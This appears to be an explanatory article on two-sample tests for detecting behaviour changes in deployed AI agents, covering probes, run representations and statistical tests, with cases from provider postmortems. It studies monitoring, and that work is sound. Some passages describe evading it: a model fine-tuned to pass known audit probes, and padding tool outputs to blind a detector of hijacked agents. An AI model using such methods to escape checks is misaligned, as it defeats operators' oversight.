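# Two-sample tests for detecting changes in AI agent behaviour

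## What changes in a deployed agent, and what a two-sample test asks

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations could plausibly come from the same probability distribution. Medical researchers use such tests to compare patients on a drug with patients on a placebo. An AI agent is a language model together with its prompts, tools and surrounding software, acting over several steps. When operators monitor an agent, each observation in the test is a run, which is one complete episode of the agent on one task, including everything the agent did and observed (many papers call it a trajectory). An operator can compare last month's runs with this week's to judge whether the agent's behaviour has changed or chance could plausibly explain the difference.

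A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and usually picks among them at random, so the same agent on the same task may search the web first in one run and open a file first in another. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which question-answering agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. Two batches of runs will therefore differ even if the agent hasn't changed, and the operator needs a rule for deciding how much difference is too much. For a single category, such as the first tool an agent calls, the operator can use a standard textbook test. Comparing whole runs, which mix text and actions, requires kernel tests, which are based on a score of how similar two runs are.

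### How a run arises

A run begins when a user submits a task. The environment, meaning the files, websites and programs within the agent's reach, presents a first observation. The agent picks an action in the light of everything that has happened so far, the environment responds, and the two alternate until the agent stops or reaches a limit on steps. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, multiply the probabilities of these events to obtain the probability of the whole run:

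$$P(\tau) = w(x)\; p_0(o_0 \mid x) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $x$ is the task, $w(x)$ is the probability that this task arrives, and $p_0(o_0 \mid x)$ is the probability of the first observation given the task. At step $t$ the history $h_t$ contains the task and all observations and actions so far. The agent takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, and the environment returns observation $o_{t+1}$ with probability $E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. The run ends after $T$ actions. The agent's behaviour distribution is the probability distribution over all possible runs. The same term is also used for the distribution of any one measured feature of the runs.

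Because the formula is a product, small changes at each step compound. An agent that takes its usual action with probability 0.95 at each of twelve steps follows its usual route from start to finish in 54% of runs. If an update lowers that probability to 0.90, the share drops to 28%.

Each factor has its own sources of change:

| Factor | What it describes | What can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | the tasks that arrive | new users, new uses, a change in the task mix (the proportions of different kinds of task) |
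| $p_0$ | the state of the environment at the start | different files, accounts or data |
| $\pi$ | the agent's choice of action | model weights, quantization, serving hardware, system prompt, memory, the list of available tools |
| $E$ | the environment's responses | tool updates, redesigned websites, outages |

The formula has no separate terms for the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the agent's memory. Fujikawa and colleagues treat an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that controls which parts of the history and which instructions the model receives, and $\pi$ includes both. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) list changes to the model such as fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, distillation into another model, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision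 to save money. They add that a different graphics processor, a compiler optimisation or a routing error can alter the output even if the weights stay the same.

Changes to tools fall under two rows of the table. Adding a tool to the agent's list changes $\pi$. Changing how an existing tool works changes $E$, and the agent's actions may then shift even though $\pi$ is the same, because the agent now encounters different histories. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments that changed partway through a sequence of tasks. The average number of tool rounds per task (a round is one agent turn with its tool calls and their results) rose from 10.72 over the three tasks before the change to 12.70 on the first affected task, then fell to 11.21 by the fourth. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several redundant tools and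 secretly switched, mid-session, which of them worked reliably. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices.

Users can change the behaviour distribution by bringing a different mix of tasks, even if nobody alters the agent or its tools. Suppose an agent uses the shell, a command line for running programs, as its first tool in 40% of debugging tasks and 10% of all other tasks. If a third of the tasks are debugging, the agent uses the shell first in 20% of runs. If debugging grows to two thirds of the tasks, the rate rises to 30%.

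### Silent changes in practice

Providers have documented several changes that reached users unannounced. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude models between August and early September 2025. The first, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouted traffic, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A random sample of 200 of these requests would be expected to include one or two misrouted requests at the initial rate and about 32 at the peak. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The third, in a compiler, could exclude the most probable next word fragment when the model generated text. Chauvin and colleagues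 cite the episode as a change that went undetected for weeks, alongside three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompts of Grok, the chatbot on X.

In spring 2026, changes to the harness caused problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users complained of worse results from early March, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and announced this in a dialog inside the product. On 26 March it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent kept working but lost its record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. On 16 April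 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. Each change had affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and the company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI found no single large cause when it investigated similar complaints about Codex, its own programming agent. The investigation found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, a rise in the share of sessions in which a summary replaced a long history, and a sampling bug that made replies switch language mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more external tools to the agent over time. Several factors in the formula had therefore changed slightly at the same time.

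Users can see such shifts in their own logs, though the cause is harder to establish. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), is an analysis, written by Claude, of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The number of files the agent read for each file it edited fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in mid-March. The post attributes the drop to a cut in the model's reasoning, but the weekly ratio was already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. In early March the user also moved from a few concurrent sessions to ten or more, on a wider set of projects. InfoQ (2026), a software news site that credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, notes that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim in it.

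### The vocabulary of testing, on one example

For example, an agent might have three tools, for searching, editing files and running shell commands. An operator could record which tool the agent calls first in each of 200 earlier runs and 200 later ones.

| First tool call | Earlier runs | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 (50%) | 80 (40%) |
| Edit | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| Shell | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) |

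The earlier runs are the reference sample, which represents accepted behaviour, and the later runs are the current sample. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. It concerns the probabilities behind the runs, so the fact that 40 and 60 differ is not enough to refute it.

To test the claim, the operator chooses a statistic, a single number that grows as the samples become more different. Here the statistic is the gap between the two shell rates, which is 10 percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The shell rate across all 400 runs is 25%. If the agent used the shell at that rate in both periods, and the runs were independent, a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would occur in between 2% and 3% of such comparisons. A different statistic gives a different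 p-value for the same runs. Pearson's chi-squared, which includes all three tools, gives about 4.5%. Neither figure is the probability that the agent is unchanged, because that also depends on how common changes are, which can't be determined from the 400 runs.

The operator fixes a threshold before seeing the data, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no higher. The threshold controls the probability of a false alarm (a Type I error), in which the test rejects although nothing has changed. At 5%, about five in every hundred comparisons of an unchanged agent with itself raise a false alarm. Power is the probability that the test rejects when a given change has occurred. If the true shell rate has gone from 20% to 30%, a test on the shell rate with 200 runs on each side detects the change about six times in ten. If it has gone from 20% to 22%, the same test detects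 the change less than once in ten. A stricter threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the power. Raising the power without more false alarms requires more runs or a better-chosen statistic.

Chauvin and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the model's parameters have not changed. For a test on runs, the null hypothesis is that the distribution of runs has not changed, and either hypothesis can be true when the other is false. The misrouting of August 2025 changed what users received without changing the model's weights. No test on runs could detect an update to the weights that left every action probability the same, but an operator who cares about behaviour would have no need to detect it.

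### Three comparisons

The meaning of a rejection depends on where the two samples come from. A customer may want to know whether a deployed system matches a trusted reference. Some companies resell access to well-known models through an API, the interface other software uses to call a model, and a reseller can save money by serving a quantized version or a cheaper model. If the model is openly published, the auditor can run it on its own hardware and compare. For a closed model, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the vendor's official API as the reference. This comparison cannot detect a change that affects both sides equally, such as an update to the official model that the reseller passes on.

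Comparing an agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour requires only stored runs, not an outside reference. Chauvin and colleagues record the model's output on selected prompts in an initialisation stage, then send the same prompts again in a later detection stage. The weakness of this approach is that the baseline may already contain a fault. An operator who had started recording Claude Sonnet 4 on 10 August 2025 would have had the routing fault in the reference sample from the first day.

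The third comparison is between test conditions and live use, and the two Anthropic cases show why an operator would want it. In 2026, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' daily use reproduced the complaints at first. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. OpenAI did the same for all its internal use of Codex during its investigation. However, live users bring different tasks from those in a test suite, so the task mix $w$ will almost certainly differ, and a rejection reveals little about the agent unless the operator gives it the same tasks in both settings.

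### Average scores and behaviour

The usual way to check an updated agent is to run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and compare the average scores. A score reduces each run to one mark, so very different distributions of runs can have the same average. Suppose the agent in the example completed 164 of its 200 tasks in each period. Its success rate is 82% both times, even though it used the shell as a first step 50% more often in the second period. For an operator who worries about deleted files, that increase may matter more than the unchanged success rate.

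In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) give a real example. They asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told the models to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 in March 2023 scored 49.6%, and GPT-4 in June scored 51.1%. Despite these similar scores, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "No" first and then write out its reasoning, whereas GPT-4 skipped the reasoning and replied in 3.9 characters on average. Both models scored about 50% because they called most numbers composite and half the numbers were prime. The same tendency would have scored much higher on a set with no primes.

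Scores are more likely to miss changes in agents, because many routes can lead to the same result. Tibo reports that one Codex update cut token usage by about 10% while performance stayed equal on a number of evaluations. Fujikawa and colleagues show eleven models that all completed the same household task in a text-based simulation, some by shorter routes than others. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the bugs of 2025 because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a run can go wrong in the middle and still earn full marks. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, generalise the point from older work in robotics, where a controller restricted to full power or none matched the scores of conventional controllers but could damage a physical machine.

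Scores have the advantage of showing whether a change is good or bad. GPT-4's accuracy on the prime numbers, for example, fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June 2023. A two-sample test on behaviour detects improvements, harmless changes of style and real damage without distinguishing between them, so someone must still look at the runs to find out which occurred.

Early research on changes in models compared average scores, and later work introduced statistical tests. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily, and tracked the scores. Drawing on 2021 work about shifts in simpler commercial classifiers, Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. They measured drift as a difference of means and did not formally test whether chance could explain it. Model Equality Testing,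 which Gao and colleagues published in 2025, applied a two-sample test to models' text output, and behavioural shift auditing adapted testing to outputs that arrive one after another. In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost of testing by checking only the first token of the reply, using prompts for which the model gives its top choices nearly equal probability. By September of that year Wang and colleagues had applied the two-sample test to actions by comparing how often a model picks each of several equivalent tools.

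## Collecting comparable runs and turning them into data

Before running any test, the operator has to decide which runs belong in each sample and what to record about each one. Poorly chosen runs can produce a difference that has nothing to do with the agent, and the test can miss a change that matters if the recorded data don't reflect it.

### Fixed probes and live traffic

A probe is a fixed task or prompt that the operator gives the agent to test it. If last month's agent and this month's agent receive the same probes in the same proportions, the task mix $w$ is the same in both samples and cannot explain a difference. The operator can also freeze the environment, for example by serving saved copies of web pages. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the agent's choices, $\pi$.

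Wang and colleagues built a probe of this kind for AgentProv. Each of its 20 templates pairs a neutral request with several tools that do the same job. One template asks for a team meeting on Thursday at 2pm and offers four calendar tools with different names and identical descriptions. Since any of the four would work, the choice reflects the model's habits rather than its competence. The auditor sends each template 50 times, which gives 1,000 tool choices per system. Requests avoid product names, tool descriptions match in length and structure, and the tools appear in a random order in each sample. A reply without a tool call counts as a separate outcome, as does a call that can't be parsed, so the data still change if a model stops calling tools.

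Probes show only the behaviour they elicit, so templates about calendars and email provide no evidence about how an agent behaves forty steps into a debugging session. A probe that opens a fresh session each time would never have triggered the Claude Code bug that affected only idle sessions. Cherep and colleagues describe a similar problem in robotics. A simple oscillator that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned walking controllers on the usual benchmarks. The difference appeared only under conditions such as sensor noise, where the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. The researchers argue for deliberately varying the environment. For an agent, that could mean probes in which a tool fails, a file is missing or a session resumes after a long pause.

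A provider that wants to hide a change can also prepare for known probes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 templates. Their test detected no difference on those templates (p = 1.00), but it did detect one on 12 templates outside the training set (p = 0.013). They advise auditors to keep some probes private and replace them regularly. Each replacement needs a new reference sample, because the comparison is valid only if both samples come from the same probes.

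Live runs cover real use, including requests nobody would think to write as a probe, but the users may have changed instead of the agent. In the earlier example, the agent's shell rate rose only because users brought more debugging tasks. Comparing debugging runs with debugging runs, and other runs with other runs, removes the difference. This works only for distinctions the operator has recorded. If users bring harder bugs than before and difficulty isn't recorded, the debugging runs will differ even though the agent hasn't changed.

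One compromise is to draw a random sample of real tasks, store them with their files, and rerun them on each version of the agent. This keeps the task mix constant and close to real use. But the stored tasks gradually go out of date, and any task that sends an email or moves money needs a simulated environment.

### Drawing the two samples

The operator should sample whole runs rather than individual actions, because actions within a run depend on one another. Two hundred runs of twelve steps contain 2,400 actions, but these carry less information than 2,400 independent actions would. The sample should be random and include runs that failed or timed out.

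Cleaning rules that suit one study can hide the changes a two-sample test is meant to detect. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks to find traits that distinguish one model from another. They discarded runs with fewer than five steps, kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness, and balanced successes against failures where they could. If an update made an agent give up after three steps, the five-step rule would discard the runs that showed the change. Balancing successes and failures would hide a fall in the success rate.

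Both samples need the same settings, such as the limit on steps and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a higher temperature modestly weakened models' preferences among tools, so changing the temperature alone can shift the data. The format of a request can matter too. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) reports, without giving figures, that a service for access decisions answered the same question differently depending on whether it arrived in natural language from the user interface or as structured fields through the API. If this case is typical, a rise in API traffic between two samples could look like a change in the agent.

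Time of day matters because a provider's servers and load vary. An operator who collected the whole current sample in the worst hour of the Claude Sonnet 4 routing fault would have overstated the fault's effect over the week. An auditor who compares a reseller with the official API can interleave requests to the two in random order, so that general network trouble affects both. To compare two periods, an operator can spread each sample over the same weekdays and hours.

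Tool order has a large effect on which tool a model chooses. *BiasBusters* used ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests per group, and sent each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. It measured position bias as the share of choices that would have to move for all five positions to be chosen equally often. This share ranged from 17% for Qwen3 235B to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two models shown identical tool listings favoured the first-listed tool by 72 percentage points. For one model, the gap disappeared whenever a stated limit on what a tool could handle decided the choice.

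A harness update that lists the same tools in a new order can look like a change in the model's preferences. Shuffling the list in every probe run, with the same random orders for both samples, prevents this. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) balances the positions and estimates the effect of position alongside the effects of the descriptions. In live runs, the operator should record the order but not change it, because users experience its effects on the deployed agent's behaviour.

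The log for each run should include the model identifier, system prompt, harness version, sampling settings, and the name, description and position of every tool. Tool descriptions matter because editing one can raise a tool's use more than tenfold, according to earlier work cited in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*.

Good logs also make it possible to partly correct for differences in task and harness after the runs are collected. Zhao and colleagues model each feature of a run as an overall mean plus separate effects for the task, the harness and the model, then subtract the task and harness effects. They include the model term because, if a harness is used mostly with one model, the estimated harness effect would otherwise include part of that model's effect. In monitoring, no regression can separate the effects of a new harness and a new model that are introduced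 on the same day.

### Tool choices, counts and run features

A representation is a rule $f$ that turns a run $\tau$ into data $f(\tau)$, such as a category, a list of numbers or a text. If the operator applies the same rule to both samples, a difference between the two periods in the distribution of $f(\tau)$ implies a difference in the distribution of runs. However, the distribution of runs can change without changing the distribution of $f(\tau)$ if $f$ discards the information that distinguishes the two periods.

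Suppose the agent with three tools produces these two runs:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search | Edit | Shell | Edit |
| B | Search | Shell | Edit | Edit |

Tool categories take little compute and are easy to interpret, and they are available even when an API returns only the tool call without any text. They don't record how the agent used a tool, so a first tool call that lists a directory and one that deletes it both count as "shell".

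Each run has one search, two edits and one shell command, so counting every call doesn't separate them either, but measuring the order of calls does. Fujikawa and colleagues compare runs in four ways: the mix of action types, the first action, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, and the overlap in pairs of consecutive actions. Runs A and B have the same mix and the same first action. Turning one into the other takes two changes in a sequence of four, a distance of 0.5. They share one of five distinct pairs, a distance of 0.8. If an update led the agent to run commands before editing files instead of afterwards, only the last two measures would detect it.

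Zhao and colleagues computed far more features, 318 in total. A language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, and 211 features based on these labels describe how often each behaviour occurs, which behaviours occur together, which follow which, and whether they come early or late in the run. The other 107 come from a dictionary-based program that counts types of words in the agent's own prose.

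Zhao and colleagues then kept only the 79 features that passed three checks. One check, which is useful to any operator, tests whether a feature's averages are reliable. For each model and task, they split the runs at random into two halves and average the feature in each half. They then compute the correlation $r$ between the two averages across all combinations of model and task. The reliability is $2r/(1+r)$, and they require at least 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. If a feature fails, its averages depend on a few unusual runs. Another check keeps only features that differ between models. This suits a study of model traits but not monitoring, because a feature that is the same for all models may still shift when someone rewrites the system prompt.

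Tool counts fail badly when an agent uses tools that were not in the training data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on a benchmark with 103 tools and applied them to runs from another with 67, only seven of which were also in the first. Their count representation has one column per training tool, so a run that uses only unknown tools becomes a vector of zeros. About 70% of the runs in the second benchmark contained no known tool, so they all became the same vector, whether the agent had read a calendar or sent money. In a separate experiment, Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names within the first benchmark. The detector that combined counts with behavioural features became worse at ranking attacked runs above harmless ones than a detector that used behavioural features alone.

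Those detectors were trained classifiers, but zero vectors also cause problems in two-sample tests. Suppose the operator takes the columns from old reference runs, and the agent then moves to a new set of tools. Two later samples could use the new tools in completely different ways and still look identical, because their vectors would all be zeros. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare vectors, is undefined for a zero vector because it divides by the vector's length. The simplest fix is to build the list of tools from the two samples combined. A single column for "unknown tool" helps less, because it shows that the agent is using something new but not what it is.

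Features can also measure the environment instead of the agent. The strongest behavioural feature in Abbasi and colleagues' detector was the average length of the text that tools returned. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to one tool output in each attacked run, the share of attacks that the combined detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. In a test for change, a website that starts serving longer pages would shift the same feature even if the agent had not changed.

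### Judge scores, text and embeddings

An operator can use a second language model to judge properties that are hard to count, such as whether a step helped the task along. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used three judge models to assess 600 runs, with each run's agent and earlier label hidden. A verdict needed two of the three votes, and cases where all three disagreed counted as ambiguous. When comparing two periods, the operator should also hide the date of each run. Both samples should be scored in shuffled order and by the same version of the judge, because an update to the judge could otherwise look like an update to the agent.

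With these precautions, a judge's mistakes affect both samples alike, so they do not create false alarms, but they can still hide a change. If three judges each make independent mistakes in 10% of cases, their majority vote is wrong in only 2.8%, but judges that share a weakness will make the same mistakes. Pinjari (2026), in *AgentDrift*, checked 1,200 synthetic runs by hand and found that the screening judge had failed on "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

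Raw text keeps almost everything the agent wrote, including its language, formatting and tone. A test that compares replies character by character can detect very slight rewording, but it also reacts to irrelevant details. In the synthetic benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used for training, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs and 5% of attacked ones. A detector based on word frequencies was almost perfect on that benchmark and no better than chance on the other. An operator's logs contain similar traces, such as mentions of the month in which a run took place. Zhao and colleagues remove code, file paths, web addresses and terminal output before counting words, and exclude all text that the agent did not write. But Abbasi and colleagues found that masking names or removing digits made almost no difference to their detector, because the telltale wording was spread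 over many words.

An embedding is a vector of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. Replies that say the same thing in different words usually get similar vectors, which makes an embedding test less sensitive to phrasing than a character test. Embeddings also avoid the zero-vector problem. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors embeds the text of each step (tool name, arguments and observation), so a new tool gets an ordinary vector. When the researchers withheld an entire domain and its tools from training, this detector held up much better than the one that used sequences of tool names. What it learned still did not carry over to the second benchmark, where it did no better than chance.

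Text and embeddings can also cover an agent's written reasoning. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that approves 73% of credit applications both before and after a change, but for different reasons. A test on approvals would miss the change, but a test on embeddings of the written reasoning might detect it. The paper calls this a proxy because the stated reasoning may not be the process that produced the decision.

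### Next-action probabilities

All the representations so far require runs from both versions of the agent. Agent Behavior Maps, the method of Fujikawa and colleagues, instead gives every agent the same recorded runs and reads off how probable the agent finds each recorded action. At step $t$ of recorded run $r$, agent $i$ receives the history $h_{rt}$ in whatever form its harness would present it, and the method records the log-probability of the action actually taken, $\ell_{i,rt} = \log \pi_i(a_{rt} \mid h_{rt})$. With $M$ steps in total and an average of $\bar{\ell}_i$, the coordinates of agent $i$ and its distance from agent $j$ are

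$$z_{i,rt} = \frac{\ell_{i,rt} - \bar{\ell}_i}{\sqrt{M}}, \qquad D_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

Suppose the recorded action is a shell command that last month's agent would choose with probability 0.20 and this month's with 0.30. With this method, the operator can read both probabilities directly, whereas comparing runs would require estimating them from hundreds of samples. Any difference beyond small numerical variation between machines is a real change in $\pi$ at that point, so the operator doesn't need to test whether it arose by chance, only judge whether it is large enough to matter.

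Fujikawa and colleagues placed 100 language models on such a map using 500 recorded runs with 10,388 steps. To check the distances, they ran eight models and directly measured how much the models' distributions of runs differed. Across the 28 pairs, the map distances were in nearly the same order as the measured differences (a rank correlation of 0.95) but were typically 7.5 times as large. The mathematical guarantee covers only agents that behave almost alike. This restriction may matter less for monitoring, which usually compares two versions of one agent.

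The method gives no information about situations that never arise in the recorded runs. It also needs the log-probability of a given action, which many commercial APIs do not return, so Fujikawa and colleagues could use only open-weight models. Subtracting the average can hide changes too. Suppose an updated agent gives a new tool 30% of the probability at every step and takes it proportionally from all other actions. Every recorded action then becomes less likely by the same factor, the subtraction cancels the change, and the distance between the old and updated agents is zero. An operator who uses the map for monitoring should therefore compare the averages $\bar{\ell}_i$ as well.

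### Do standard tests suit agents at all?

Pandey argues that existing methods for detecting drift are of limited use for agents because they assume structured inputs and single-number outputs. Agents write natural language, make decisions in sequence and depend on tools, which Pandey says makes their data "not amenable to standard distributional tests". This is true of raw runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares two samples of single numbers, so it cannot be applied to runs directly.

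Two-sample tests can be applied to data derived from runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits the number of steps per run, and the chi-squared test suits tool choices. Kernel tests need only a score for how similar two runs are. Pandey's framework tracks the distribution of output categories. In one of its simulations, which covered five windows of 100 outputs each, the number of categories in use fell from 20 to 8 and then to 3, while accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%. If the outputs in the first window were spread fairly evenly, about 60 of them fell into the 12 categories that had disappeared when the count reached 8. A chi-squared test comparing those 60 outputs with none in the later window would overwhelmingly reject the hypothesis that the distribution had stayed the same.

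One of the framework's custom scores, the entropy score, does worse than that. It rose from 0.965 in the first window to 0.973 in the fourth, when only eight categories remained, because it measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories still in use. Part of Pandey's objection still holds, because every representation discards some information, which a standard test cannot recover.

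### The hidden-prompt experiment

Wang and colleagues compared several of these representations on the same models. API providers often add their own system prompt to a customer's request without disclosing it. To study the effect, the researchers kept the weights, sampling settings and chat format of five small open-weight models fixed and changed only the system prompt. They used a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens (word fragments), and tested each version against the same model with no system prompt.

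The comparison included four tests. AgentProv compares tool choices, and Model Equality Testing compares replies character by character. The rank-based uniformity test scores each reply by how probable its words are under the reference model, then ranks that score among the scores of 100 replies from the reference. The fourth test, which the researchers adapted from a model-identification tool called LLMmap, compares embeddings of the replies. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals that treat the 15 comparisons as independent.

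| Test | Single space | Short prompt | Long prompt | Total rejections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProv (tool choices) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 | 0–32% |
| Adapted LLMmap (embeddings) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 4–48% |
| Rank-based uniformity test (text) | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Model Equality Testing (text) | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 | 38–88% |

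These intervals understate the uncertainty, because the 15 comparisons involve only five models and each model tends to react in its own way. Three models account for nine of Model Equality Testing's ten rejections. It rejected more often than AgentProv for four models, and neither test rejected for the fifth. A result this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. AgentProv and the embedding test disagreed on only two comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show which of them is less affected by hidden prompts.

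A follow-up with six models, four of them from the original five, supports the contrast between tool choices and text. When the system prompt was a safety policy or an agent framework's instructions, AgentProv rejected the null hypothesis in 2 of 12 comparisons, Model Equality Testing in 8, and the rank-based test in all 12. But the tests also used different prompts. Those for Model Equality Testing requested continuations of Wikipedia passages and those for AgentProv requested tool calls, so the results compare whole procedures, not just representations.

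Wang and colleagues count all these rejections as false positives because the weights never changed. That is correct if the question is which model a provider serves. An auditor who saw the effect of a system prompt and accused an honest reseller of swapping models would be making a serious mistake.

If the question is whether behaviour has changed, the many rejections in the experiment are best read as correct detections of changes in what the models wrote. When the researchers compared 36 models with themselves without changing the prompt, Model Equality Testing never rejected and the rank-based test rejected twice, about as often as a 5% threshold allows. AgentProv's one rejection also plausibly reflects a real change, since the long prompt altered the format of Gemma-3-1B's tool calls, which would matter to an operator whose software has to parse them.

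Users soon ignore a test that reacts to every harmless edit, such as a single space, which is a good reason to prefer tool choices when only actions matter. But a test based on tool choices can miss more substantial changes. AgentProv also accepted a version of Qwen2.5-7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which both text tests rejected. A probe of tool preferences might well have missed the word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt.

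The operator should choose a representation based on the harm they fear. If they worry about deleted files, the data should include shell commands and their arguments. If customers read the agent's replies, the data should include the text of those replies or its embeddings. After a deliberate change to the system prompt, the operator can collect a new reference sample so that later alarms concern only unplanned changes.

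## Computing the difference between two samples

Once the operator has a number, category, text or vector for each run, they need a single figure for how far apart the two samples are. Some of the many ways to compute it cannot detect certain changes, however many runs the operator collects.

### Tests for one feature

Pearson's chi-squared test compares categories. It starts from the counts that each sample would contain if both had the same proportions. In the running example, 180 of the 400 runs begin with a search, 120 with an edit and 100 with the shell, so each sample of 200 would contain 90, 60 and 50. The statistic squares the gap between each observed count $O$ and its expected count $E$, divides by $E$, and adds up the results:

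$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = 2\cdot\frac{10^2}{90} + 2\cdot\frac{0^2}{60} + 2\cdot\frac{10^2}{50} = 6.22$$

The statistic has two degrees of freedom, because once the totals are fixed, two of the counts determine the rest. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is $e^{-\chi^2/2}$, which gives the 4.5% quoted earlier.

Dividing by the expected count gives rare categories more weight. Searches fell by 20 runs and shell calls rose by 20, but shell calls contribute 4.00 to the statistic and searches only 2.22. This weighting suits an operator who worries about rare, dangerous actions, but the textbook p-value becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five.

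For a number, such as the steps in a run, the operator can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At every value $t$, it compares the share of each sample that lies at or below $t$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \max_t \left| F_{\text{ref}}(t) - F_{\text{cur}}(t) \right|$$

Suppose 60% of the earlier runs finish within ten steps but only 45% of the later ones do, and this is the largest gap at any number of steps. Then $D$ is 0.15, and with 200 runs on each side the p-value is about 2%. The test also responds to changes that don't affect the average. If half the runs become shorter and half become longer, $D$ will increase even if the average stays the same.

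In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) applied this test to features of generated text. They had five older OpenAI models each write 22,000 items (fictional reviews, news stories and tweets) and measured features such as word count, sentiment and the share of long words. Word count and the share of long words reliably distinguished one model's text from another's, but the frequency of common verbs did not.

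The researchers then compared collections that mixed text from two of the models in proportions a few percentage points apart. With 11,000 items per collection, the word-count test detected a three-point difference in 97% of comparisons but never detected a two-point difference. Comparing the share of long words had worked well when one model replaced another entirely, but it did not detect even a ten-point difference in the mixtures.

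These rates probably don't apply to independent samples. A 5% threshold should produce some false alarms, but no feature produced any rejections at a difference of one point. The compared collections probably shared much of their text, which would remove most of the chance variation. Detection is also harder for an operator with 200 runs on each side, because $D$ must reach about 0.14 for a rejection at 5%. An update that affects 3% of runs can shift the true shares by at most 0.03, so the test would detect it only by chance.

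In another experiment, Dima and colleagues added a line to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B telling the model to ignore the statement "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Across 3,000 book reviews, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. A matching line about the brightest and happiest LLM also lowered the average, to 0.48. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected both changes with p-values below $10^{-24}$, although they were hard to notice in individual reviews. The researchers had to look at the averages to learn that the second line had lowered sentiment.

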